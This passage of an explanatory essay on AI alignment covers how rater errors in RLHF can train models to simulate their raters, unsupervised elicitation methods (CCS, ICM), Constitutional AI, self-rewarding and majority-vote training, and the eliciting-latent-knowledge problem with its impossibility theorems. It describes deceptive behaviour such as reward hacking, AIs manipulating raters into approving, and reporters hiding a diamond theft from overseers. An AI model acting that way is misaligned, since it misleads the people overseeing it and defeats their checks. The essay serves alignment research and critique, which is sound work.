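where V is its true value and X is the rater's error. If V and X are independent, and extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors, then selecting for ever higher ratings also selects for ever higher true value. Another commenter doubted the independence. Patterned errors give good grounds for that doubt, because the size of the error depends on features of the very thing the rater is judging, and a model can learn to produce those features.

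Wentworth also argued that the damage would spread. He expects an AI to form a concept of human happiness much like ours, even without any labels, which is the first half of the pointer argument. But he expects ratings to direct the AI's planning towards its concept of the rating process instead, because that is what gets rewarded whenever the two differ during training. A system that plans everything around one concept will use that concept in every situation, including those where the ratings had been accurate.

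Tyre objected that training would punish the crude versions of this, because raters would give terrible marks to a plan to lock them into mechanical suits that always press the thumbs-up button. Wentworth answered that an AI given the opportunity in a simulation might refrain because it reasons that the real raters, who are watching, would disapprove. Training would reinforce that reasoning. Outside the simulation, the people in the suits would be the real raters, so the same reasoning would lead the AI to use the suits. This would require the AI to understand accurately where its ratings come from, but not to have a hidden long-term plan.

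Tyre still doubted that training would eliminate every simpler generalization. Early in training, an AI has no detailed picture of the rating process. It learns that stabbing people is bad and shooting them is bad, and might generalize to respecting people's bodies. He acknowledged that this required the AI to generalize just the right amount. If it generalized too little, it might avoid only knives with handles like those it had seen in training. If it generalized too far, it would conclude that all these lessons were about what raters will mark down.

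Wentworth thought the broader generalization was likely for highly capable AI, because he thinks general intelligence consists mostly of using a model of the world to search for plans, not of fixed urges. Tyre pointed to GPT-4, which was fairly general, but he guessed it was closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Neither offered evidence about how GPT-4 works internally. Tyre came to see the argument as a good guess about a kind of system that would probably surprise everyone.

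The 100 code samples help to locate this disagreement. Imagine that the model has a single dial, w, which runs from 0 for always following intent to 1 for always simulating the rater. With patterned errors, its expected score is

90 + 10w

Each turn of the dial towards 1 raises the score slightly. Only the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point pushes the dial back, so with enough training, ten errors can change how the model handles every kind of code. If the model instead has a separate dial for each kind of code, only the dial for prefix checks affects the score. The others stay where they were, because both strategies score the same on the remaining 90 samples.

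Nobody knows in general which picture is closer to a real network. The reward can't distinguish them, because a policy that follows intent except on prefix checks earns 100 points, the same as one that simulates the rater throughout. A model can learn one or two rater blind spots as exceptions, but if there are hundreds, a single account of how raters think would cover them all more simply. A base model that has read many code reviews already has much of that account. Varied errors are therefore more likely to change the whole policy than the same number of errors of one kind.

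How a developer trains the model matters too. One commenter on the dialogue suspected that the two camps were imagining different kinds of AI. The commenter thought the shaping view made sense for a model trained like ChatGPT, but not for an AI that keeps finding new information and building it into its thinking.

Towards the end, Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth said it roughly would, since honest answers would no longer lose reward, but the AI might still come to want the ratings themselves, because perfect raters would reward that aim as much as honesty. Tyre then proposed a weaker condition, that raters know everything the AI knows. Wentworth thought that might be enough to make the ratings safe. But he added that anyone who could read an AI's knowledge that well would do better to point its planning directly at the right concept than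 to keep rating its answers.

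## The case for training on the model's own judgments

If a model trained on a rater's verdicts learns the rater's systematic mistakes, developers could stop using those verdicts. Supporters of this approach argue that a base model already has concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and that teaching them again through fallible labels risks distorting them. They propose having the model use its existing concepts to judge new cases, then training it on those judgments.

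### Eliciting a concept instead of teaching it

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue that human supervision becomes less reliable as tasks get harder. In their view, base models already represent mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers shouldn't need to teach a model much about these concepts, only get it to use them, which the paper calls elicitation. Most of the team works at Anthropic, and the first author, Jiaxin Wen, also led the 2024 experiment on programs that misled reviewers.

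The paper cites other researchers' evidence that base models can already do much of what further training seems to add. Given enough attempts at a problem, a base model finds a correct answer about as often as the same model after further training, or more often. Much of what further training changes is style, such as the connecting words between sentences. This evidence is weaker support than it looks, because elicitation needs a model that can judge answers, and a model that gets one attempt in a hundred right may not be able to identify which one. The paper also cites more directly relevant findings that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its reasoning is correct.

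The argument is strongest where people judge worse than the model does. Wen and colleagues trained a model to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, using labels the model had generated itself. It was right about 80 percent of the time, while human annotators were right about 60 percent of the time. Those annotators' labels would have been a poor guide to what the model could already do.

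Elicitation still leaves work for people. Wen, Ankner and colleagues concede in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post about the method, that it gives developers only limited control over how the model ends up behaving. People have to name the concept, for instance by asking which of two answers is "more helpful and harmless", and if a single phrase is too vague, they have to write principles that spell out what the model should do. They also have to check that the model interprets those words as they meant them, perhaps with the help of AI critics like the ones that found bugs for McAleese and colleagues. A developer would write a few sentences and inspect some results, instead of collecting the tens of thousands of verdicts that RLHF requires.

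Because of this division of labour, the method can't recover a wish that is neither in the written words nor in what the model takes those words to mean. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers poems that mention the sun. A model told only to pick the better poem can't discover this preference. Likewise, a team that wanted /safedir_old to stay readable would have to say so, whereas a reviewer from that team could have conveyed it through ratings.

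### Looking for truth in the activations

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), that tries to find what a model knows without relying on what it writes. The aim was to get around errors that raters can't detect. CCS looks for truth in the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.

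CCS starts with a yes-no question, such as whether the file function keeps out /safedir_old. It makes two statements from the question, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No", then runs both through the model and records the activations at the last token. One statement is true and the other is false. If the model detects which is true, the difference should appear somewhere in the activations.

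A more obvious difference is that one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS averages the activations of all the "Yes" statements in the dataset and subtracts this average from each of them, then does the same for the "No" statements. It then fits a probe, a simple formula that turns the adjusted activations φ(x) into a probability that statement x is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

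The weights θ pick out a direction in the space of activations, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Nobody tells the probe any correct answers. CCS chooses θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as those of a statement and its negation should. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the right-hand term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives 0 to both, the loss is 1.

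A probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero. So does a probe that gets every answer backwards, because its probabilities for a statement and its negation also add up to one and are just as confident. Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe's answers both as given and reversed, and counted whichever reading was more accurate, which requires some correct answers. They also proposed a way to tell the two readings apart without correct answers. Suppose the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, so that one must be true and the other false. The combined statement "both of these are true" must then be false, so the side the probe puts it on is the false side. They offered this as a solution in principle, and it works only if the model handles "and" correctly.

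CCS was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. Logical consistency alone can't explain why CCS would find truth, since any feature that consistently distinguishes the members of each pair can satisfy the loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes the model's knowledge is the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

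The model must also evaluate the statement's truth as it reads. A model that would find the hole in the file function if asked might not check for holes while processing the code with "Yes" attached. The probe would then have no judgment to detect.

CCS does not change the model. To train a model with it, developers would have to use the probe's outputs as labels or rewards, much as Cundy and Gleave did with their lie detectors. Burns and colleagues hoped such methods might work even on a model that had learned to deceive its raters, because the methods don't depend on what the model writes, but the researchers did not test CCS on deceptive models.

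### Searching for labels that fit together

Collin Burns is also one of the authors of the 2025 paper. Its method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), works with the model's predictions instead of its activations. Each item in the dataset is a claim, for instance that a given solution to a maths problem is right, followed by "I think this Claim is", which the model completes with True or False. ICM searches for the set of labelled claims, D, that has the highest score:

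U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability, or how well the labels predict one another:

P(D) = Σ log p(label of claim i | claim i, all the other labelled claims)

To measure how well the labels predict one another, the researchers take each claim in turn and prompt the model with all the other claims and their labels, followed by the claim without its label. They record the probability the model gives to that claim's label, then add up the logarithms of these probabilities. The logarithms are never above zero, so a total close to zero means that the labels are easy to predict from one another. If all the labels apply a concept the model knows, the model can infer the concept from the examples in the prompt and predict the remaining label with confidence.

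I(D) counts contradictions. Wen and colleagues used very simple rules: two different answers to the same question can't both be true, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The sum includes every pair of claims in both orders, so each contradiction counts twice. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency. They started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search was rejecting too many labels.

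A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings, far too many to try, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Pick another claim. It may already have a label, but the search favours unlabelled claims that share a consistency rule with labelled ones.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
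4. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the highest U.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. Keep the change if the score rose. If it fell, keep the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score, and otherwise undo it.

The search repeats steps 2 to 5. T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. If a change lowers the score by five points, the search keeps it 61 percent of the time in the first round but about 2 percent in the thousandth. Accepting some changes that lower the score early on helps the search escape labelings that no single change can improve.

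The search starts with only a few random labels as a compromise. With no labels, the model has no indication of what the task is and performs close to chance, but if every example starts with a random label, the search tends to get stuck. The repair in step 4 also helps correct labels survive among wrong ones. A correct label that contradicts an existing wrong one would otherwise lower the score, and the search might reject it, so the repair reconsiders the wrong label before the search computes the score.

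The developers then fine-tune the model on the labels. To train an assistant, they use the labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues did this with Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's large commercial models, on 5,000 pairs of outputs. The outputs were too long to fit into one prompt, so they split the pairs into groups and had the model relabel each group after training on all the others. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored the resulting assistant about as high on average as one trained on production-grade human labels, but lower on mathematics and code. This experiment doesn't show that Anthropic trains its released models this way.

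### Four statements about harm

Wen and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Hacking unit tests means getting a program to pass its automatic tests without making it work. The four statements can be labeled True or False in sixteen ways. The consistency rule, strictly worded, only excludes labelings in which both statements in a pair (1 and 2, or 3 and 4) are true, which leaves nine. In the example, the paper also assumes that exactly one statement in each pair is true, which leaves four.

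The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the probabilities in the table are invented to show how the score works. They stand for the probability the model gives each label after seeing the other three, with α = 50. The last row shows a contradictory labeling for comparison.

| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | What they call more harmless | Probability of each label | 50 × P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
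|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | honesty, correct code | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | lying, hacked tests | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | honesty, hacked tests | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, False, False, True | lying, correct code | 0.50 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, True, True, True | everything | 0.97 | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |

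The two mixed labelings score badly because no familiar idea of harm treats honesty and hacked tests alike. Given an example in which honesty is more harmless than lying, a model predicts that correct code is more harmless than cheating. The top labeling fits the ordinary meaning of "harmless" in both pairs, so it scores higher than the other three consistent labelings.

With these numbers, labeling everything true narrowly gets the highest score, even though it is nonsense. Identical labels are very easy to predict, and with α = 50 a contradiction subtracts only two points, which a 4 percent rise in the probability of a single label offsets. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

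The second row, with every label inverted, is the most worrying. Statements 1 and 2 still have opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4, so the consistency rule can't detect the inversion. The inverted labels also predict one another well, because they all apply the same concept in reverse. The model's knowledge of what "harmless" and "True" normally mean makes these labels less likely, but that knowledge may have less effect as the search goes on. A capable model that sees a hundred reversed labels in its prompt could infer that the words are being used in reverse and confidently predict the next reversed label, in which case a single correct label would look like a mistake. When Wen and colleagues started a search from only wrong labels, accuracy fell moderately but did not collapse, so the search can recover at least sometimes.

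A reward model trained on mixed labels would probably give inconsistent scores that developers would notice. One trained on the inverted labels would consistently reward lying and hacked tests, and ICM's own score would do little to reveal the problem. But a person who checked a few obvious cases would see it immediately.

Such a check would not catch labels that are correct wherever people can judge and match people's beliefs everywhere else. The labels for "a reviewer would accept this code" are consistent with one another and predict one another. They differ from the labels for "this code does what the user wants" only in cases like the /safedir function, where the person checking would make the same mistake as the reviewer. ICM picks out intent only if intent is a more natural reading of the claim for the model than a reviewer's acceptance is.

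### Models that grade outputs against written principles

Developers can also get a training signal by asking a model to judge each answer individually, without searching for a coherent set of labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues developed one such method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their earlier assistant, trained on human ratings, had learned to dodge sensitive questions because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. They wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. They replaced the human labels for harm with sixteen principles, which they called a constitution.

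The method starts with an assistant trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. It receives a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi, and usually complies. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeat this several times with other principles, then fine-tune a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

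In the reinforcement learning stage, this new assistant writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model, typically a base model, receives the conversation, one of the principles and both answers, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If the feedback model gives answer A a probability of 70 percent, the team records that probability rather than just marking A as better. The team then trains a preference model, which is a kind of reward model, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of this stage works like RLHF.

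Constitutional AI replaces human approval only in part, because human labels still define helpfulness, both in the starting assistant and in the preference model. For harm, the model judges responses by interpreting principles that people wrote. The researchers also valued that anyone can read the sixteen principles, whereas nobody can summarize what a model learns from tens of thousands of private ratings. But a preference model trained on AI judgments is still a proxy that an assistant can exploit. With too much training, the researchers' assistants became overly harsh or added stock reassurances to most of their refusals.

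### A model that is its own judge

The feedback model in Constitutional AI stays fixed while the assistant learns. Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University argued in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) that a fixed judge trained on human preferences limits how good the assistant can get. They had a single model, based on Llama 2 70B, both write the answers and grade them, so that training could improve both skills.

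The team began with 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The model had written the gradings, but the team kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as human raters had. In each round of training, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest average grades became a training pair. The team then trained the model on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair without a separate reward model. The improved model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

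Yuan and colleagues ran two such rounds after the initial training. The model got better at following instructions and its grades agreed more with human rankings, though the researchers expected such gains to level off. It did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning. They concluded that the method mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew, which is what one would expect from elicitation. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to extend the approach to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

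The grading instructions matter as much as what the model knows. The instructions used by Yuan and colleagues award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but none explicitly for truth. A model could follow them and still give five points to an answer it knows is false, because the answer looks expert. Replacing the human rater with the model doesn't by itself make correctness the training target, because the developers may ask the model the same question that the rater was in effect answering. For the file function, "Is this a clear and useful answer?" is likely to produce the reviewer's verdict, while "Can this code open a file outside /safedir?" draws on what the model knows about paths.

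A model can also write the criteria for judging its own work. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a small model writes a grading rubric for each part of a task and then scores its work against it. The model did best after its developers trained its rubric-writing on verified outcomes, which gave it some outside evidence to learn from.

### Confidence and majority vote

Some methods skip explicit grading and use the model's confidence in an answer as the reward. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) took a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and replaced its outside reward with the model's "self-certainty". On mathematics benchmarks, this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers.

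*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer:

r = log π(answer | prompt)

Training aims to change the log-odds between two answers from the current model's value by the difference in their rewards. That difference equals the log-odds the model already had. If training hits this target exactly, with no further scaling, the log-odds double, so the odds are squared. An answer that starts out twice as likely as its rival is four times as likely after one round and sixteen times as likely after two. This adds no new information. It strengthens the model's existing preferences, which helps if they are usually right, but it strengthens mistaken ones just as fast.

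Majority voting relies on agreement between a model's separate attempts. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as the label. Attempts that ended in this answer received a reward of 1, and all others received 0. The team trained on the benchmark questions but never used the answer key. One seven-billion-parameter model improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on problems from a demanding mathematics competition. Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers. It is hard to apply to the file function because two correct programs rarely have the same text. It would also reward the insecure version if most attempts made the same prefix mistake.

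The argument for voting is that correct reasoning tends to converge on one answer, while mistakes scatter. This fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it reaches the correct answer. Suppose that 30 of the 64 attempts give 12, another 22 give the correct answer, 15, and the rest are scattered. Training then rewards only the attempts that gave 12, which makes that answer more likely and increases its lead in the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle and proposes breaking it by checking answers with an outside tool.

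*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in such votes. A small sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, and that answer may be wrong. More attempts reduce the sampling error, but bias in the model's most common answer generally can't be identified without outside supervision. If the model in the example answered 6,400 times instead of 64, the vote would be even more likely to select 12.

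## Whether correct feedback is enough to single out honest answers

When a rater makes no mistakes, following intent and simulating the rater earn the same reward, so something other than the reward must determine which one training produces. Most of the theory about this comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the report.

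### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. An AI operates the building's many sensors and mechanisms. Part of the AI is a predictor, which uses the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted videos that model rates highest.

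Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while a picture of it covers the camera lens. The predicted video would show a diamond on its pedestal, and people would approve. Yet the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its activations, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. The developers want to use that knowledge by asking whether the diamond is still in the room.

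To get an answer, they attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and responds to questions. They can only train it on questions whose answers they know, so they use scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will learn to look up answers in the predictor's activations and keep doing so in scenes that no person understands.

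Two quite different reporters would do perfectly in this training. One uses honest reporting and translates the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the honest reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. The other uses rater simulation. It takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ only when a theft leaves no visible sign:

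| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Honest reporting | Rater simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | None in training | No | Yes |

The developers leave hidden thefts out of the training data because they can't label them reliably. If one got in by accident, they would label it "Yes", and training would penalize honest reporting.

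Better-informed labels rule out some dishonest reporters, but not all. A person who planned the tampering herself could label the scene correctly even if the video would fool everyone watching it. Her labels would penalise a reporter that simulates the watchers. But a reporter that checks for every trick a person could think of would also match her labels, and it would still miss a trick that depends on physics no person knows. Christiano and colleagues argue that people with AI assistants could think of more tricks, but still not all of them.

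If both reporters fit all the data, the AI will choose between them for "inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin", according to *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). Those reasons could favour honesty. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that with flawless data a model would more naturally learn to "just figure out the answer", since predicting a person's answer takes the same reasoning plus an extra step. On this reading, the danger is that the reporter works out answers for itself, much as a person would, and never learns to use the predictor's knowledge. It would then miss the hidden theft through ignorance rather than a wish to please people. The vault's owner would be misled either way, but giving the reporter a better goal would not fix its ignorance.

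### Two penalties and how a simulator could escape them

Developers might break the tie by penalising some feature that only a simulator has. The simplest candidate is complexity, because a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while an honest reporter only needs to look up facts that the predictor has already worked out. But looking them up could also require complex rules. If the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, the honest reporter needs rules for recognising a diamond among them. Those rules could grow longer as the predictor's model of the world becomes larger and stranger, while the rules for imitating a person stay the same length. Past some point, a penalty on complexity would favour the simulator.

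This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as someone can describe one coherent case, however unlikely, in which it would produce a simulator. They want a method they could trust with systems too capable to test safely. In early 2022 they invited outsiders to submit proposals, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. Every main family of proposals had a counterexample.

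One family of proposals used the fact that a simulator must contain something like a model of a person. Developers could train a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalise the reporter if the second network succeeds. An honest reporter's activations should be of little use for this task. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by performing the same calculations in a scrambled form that is hard to reuse. Scrambling makes the simulator more complicated, but if simulation starts out much simpler than honest reporting, even the scrambled version could be simpler than an honest reporter. Training that prefers simple reporters would then select the scrambled simulator, and the penalty would not prevent this.

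Another proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activations hardly change. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts to steal the diamond, each time raising a screen in front of the camera that shows a false picture of the room. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on. The camera catches the movement on the first nine attempts, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth thefts are nearly the same event, so an honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about them. A simulator reports the diamond missing the first nine times and safe the tenth time.

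However, a small change in the activations may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely alter the activations but would reverse the meaning of "the diamond is in the room". An honest reporter would have to reverse its answer and incur the penalty, while a simulator's answers might change less sharply.

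Nobody has observed a trained model evading the penalties in either way. The scrambled simulator also works only if simulation is much easier than honest reporting, which is doubtful for a language model that learned largely human concepts from human text. The counterexamples undermine any guarantee that these penalties will work, but they don't show that the penalties would usually fail. Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution to the worst case exists.

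### A causal diagram of the rater

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams. Nodes in these diagrams stand for facts, decisions and rewards, and arrows show what affects what. Arrows into a decision show what information the decision-maker has.

Applied to the file function, the diagram needs four main nodes:

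- Y is whether the function really keeps outside files out.
- D is the model's answer when someone asks whether it does.
- E is the evaluator's own verdict on the same question.
- U is the reward, which is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise.

Arrows run from D and E to U. Y has an arrow to E only if the evaluator can observe the truth directly. Otherwise Y is latent for the evaluator, who has to guess it from how the code looks and a couple of tests. No arrow runs directly from Y to U, because developers can't base a reward on a fact they don't have. In a similar example from the paper, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, a model learns from the labels, and the model later encounters code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

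An answer is truthful if it equals the actual value of Y. It is honest if it states the value that the model itself considers most probable:

Pr_A(Y = answer | what the model observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = any other value | what the model observes)

The A means that these probabilities come from the agent's own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who must rely on linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99 percent of the time and the referee repeats one of their rare mistakes, his call is honest but untruthful. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate report and gets the call wrong. He is also honest, but his error comes from a bad model of the world rather than a lack of information.

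The theorems concern agents that are "robustly capable", meaning they choose the policy with the highest expected reward under every change in circumstances. For example, suppose an AI answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements and is rewarded for being right about the actual weather. If it is robustly capable and learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind, it stops repeating the reading and infers the wind from the other instruments. The definition measures capability by the reward used in training, so an agent that excels at matching a mistaken evaluator also counts as robustly capable.

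The mathematics also assumes that the model and the developers describe the world using the same variables, so that every question clearly corresponds to something in the model's representation. This excludes the case where a predictor represents the world in terms of atoms and its owner asks about diamonds, which Christiano and colleagues treat as a central difficulty.

### When honest answers are also true

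By Theorem 4.1, if an agent's observations are enough to determine Y, then in suitable environments its best guess about Y is always correct above some level of capability. Its honest answers are then exactly the truthful ones.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt. An agent that can adapt well to every change in its environment must have learned approximately how the environment works, because it couldn't otherwise tell how the best action changes. Let δ be the agent's regret, the expected reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy. The errors in its probabilities then shrink at least in proportion to δ:

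|Pr_A(Y = y | observations) − Pr(Y = y | observations)| ≤ C × δ

C is a constant that depends on the environment. Since the observations determine Y, the real probability of the true value is 1. With invented values of 5 for C and 0.08 for δ, the agent gives the true value a probability of at least 0.6, so that value is its best guess. The same is true for any smaller regret.

If the theorem applies, developers can reward a capable agent's honesty without seeing its beliefs, by rewarding true answers. Even a less well-informed agent does best by stating its best guess if it is rewarded for being right. But the proof covers only settings in which the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. It also requires developers to know which answers are true.

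### When the rater's mistakes are learnable

Theorem 5.1 drops that last requirement. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and gives the answers the evaluator would give. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be a person.

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes,

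the most probable value of E ≠ the most probable value of Y

An evaluator's error is learnable when the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the agent knows the answer to a yes-or-no question, this happens when it can recognise a kind of case that the evaluator gets wrong more than half the time, as in the example of the 100 code samples. Errors that the agent can't predict don't count as learnable.

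The proof uses a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise, so an answer's expected reward is the probability that the evaluator agrees with it. Suppose a model knows that the file function lets outside files through, and that reviewers miss this hole 90 percent of the time. Calling the function safe earns 0.9 on average and reporting the hole earns 0.1, so any agent that maximises reward calls it safe. By the argument behind Theorem 4.1, a capable agent also has accurate beliefs, so it gives the false answer without believing it.

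The formal version of the theorem requires optimal behaviour only in the training conditions, and it defines an agent as dishonest if it gives even one dishonest answer. The theorem therefore does not resolve Tyre and Wentworth's disagreement about whether a few patterned errors change the whole policy. It shows only that an agent which earns the most reward must reproduce those errors during training.

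### When the feedback contains no mistakes

Theorem 5.2 applies when the evaluator is always right during training but makes mistakes in some other conditions. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two possible goals. One gives a point for the answer most likely to be true, and the other for the answer that matches the evaluator's. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same answers earn full marks under both goals. An agent that always pursues the matching goal is therefore optimal in training, and a training process that doesn't favor either goal may select it. When the evaluator errs, the agent repeats the error, so its answers are no longer honest.

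For the file function, this could happen if an expert labelled every training example correctly but would have missed a more unusual flaw that was not in the examples. Labelling more examples of the same kinds would not help, because they would all fit both goals.

The "impossibility" in the paper's title means that training can't be guaranteed to produce an honest agent. An honest agent is also optimal in training, so a process that is indifferent between optimal agents may produce one. The theorem does not give the probability that it will.

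The proof's main assumption is also weaker than it sounds. A training strategy counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. So if ordinary training always led to honesty for reasons nobody had discovered, it would still count as indifferent. The conclusion is therefore close to the premise, since developers who can't rule out a simulator can't be sure of avoiding one. The proof is more useful for explaining why correct feedback can't provide that assurance, which would have to come from knowledge of how training selects among agents that do equally well.

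### What optimists would have to show

Optimists claim to have some of that knowledge. Carlsmith's argument and the pointer argument both include the claim that training starts with a model that already has human concepts and tends to use them. If so, training is more likely to produce some of the agents that would score well than others.

This tendency bears on Theorem 5.2 only if it favours honest reporting over rater simulation in particular. A general preference for human concepts over alien ones isn't enough, because "what the reviewer will believe" is a human concept too. One reason to expect a preference for honesty is that a capable model may already have computed the answer, so reporting it takes little extra computation. But the model may also have done most of the computation needed to simulate the rater. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor needs a good model of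 human behaviour anyway. They argue that a reporter which learns alongside it would almost inevitably reuse that model, and the same argument applies to a language model.

The preference would also have to last as the model becomes more capable. The Alignment Research Center describes a common view among machine learning researchers that a model that learns honesty early will stay honest, because small updates can preserve honesty while switching to dishonesty would take a larger change. One proposal based on this view would have developers train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with its own reporter, and keep the change from one reporter to the next as simple as possible. The weakest predictor might be simple enough that honest reporting is the easiest method, and every later reporter would inherit that method.

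The counterexample is a predictor that develops a new method of prediction. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules, a program can predict what comes next by tracking every cell or by tracking larger moving shapes called gliders. A predictor that has always tracked gliders might start to track cells as well, at first giving the new method very little influence. However small that influence is, an honest reporter needs a complete set of rules for translating the new method's results, and simulating a person's answers in those cases could be easier. The reporter would then be honest about what the model knows through the old method but simulate a person's answers wherever the model relies on the new one. If this happens in practice, a model's honesty about familiar matters would be poor evidence of its honesty about what it has most recently become able to understand.

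Theorem 5.2 allows honesty to be the more likely outcome, so optimists don't have to prove that simulation never happens. But to show that correct feedback usually produces honest agents, they need evidence from cases the evaluator would have judged wrongly, because honest and simulating agents behave alike in all other cases. Experiments on how models generalize from weak or mistaken labels provide some evidence of this kind.

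Developers could also try to make honesty easier to learn by varying the quality of the feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model learns from the feedback of better and worse evaluators, labeled by evaluator quality. During deployment, developers can then ask it to answer by an ideal evaluator's standards. Several entrants for the earlier prize suggested similar methods. The Alignment Research Center replied that a model might learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in training but still misses some kinds of tampering. A model that has learned how verdicts vary with quality could also behave badly when given a quality label that it never saw in training.

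### Why the reply doesn't reach learnable mistakes

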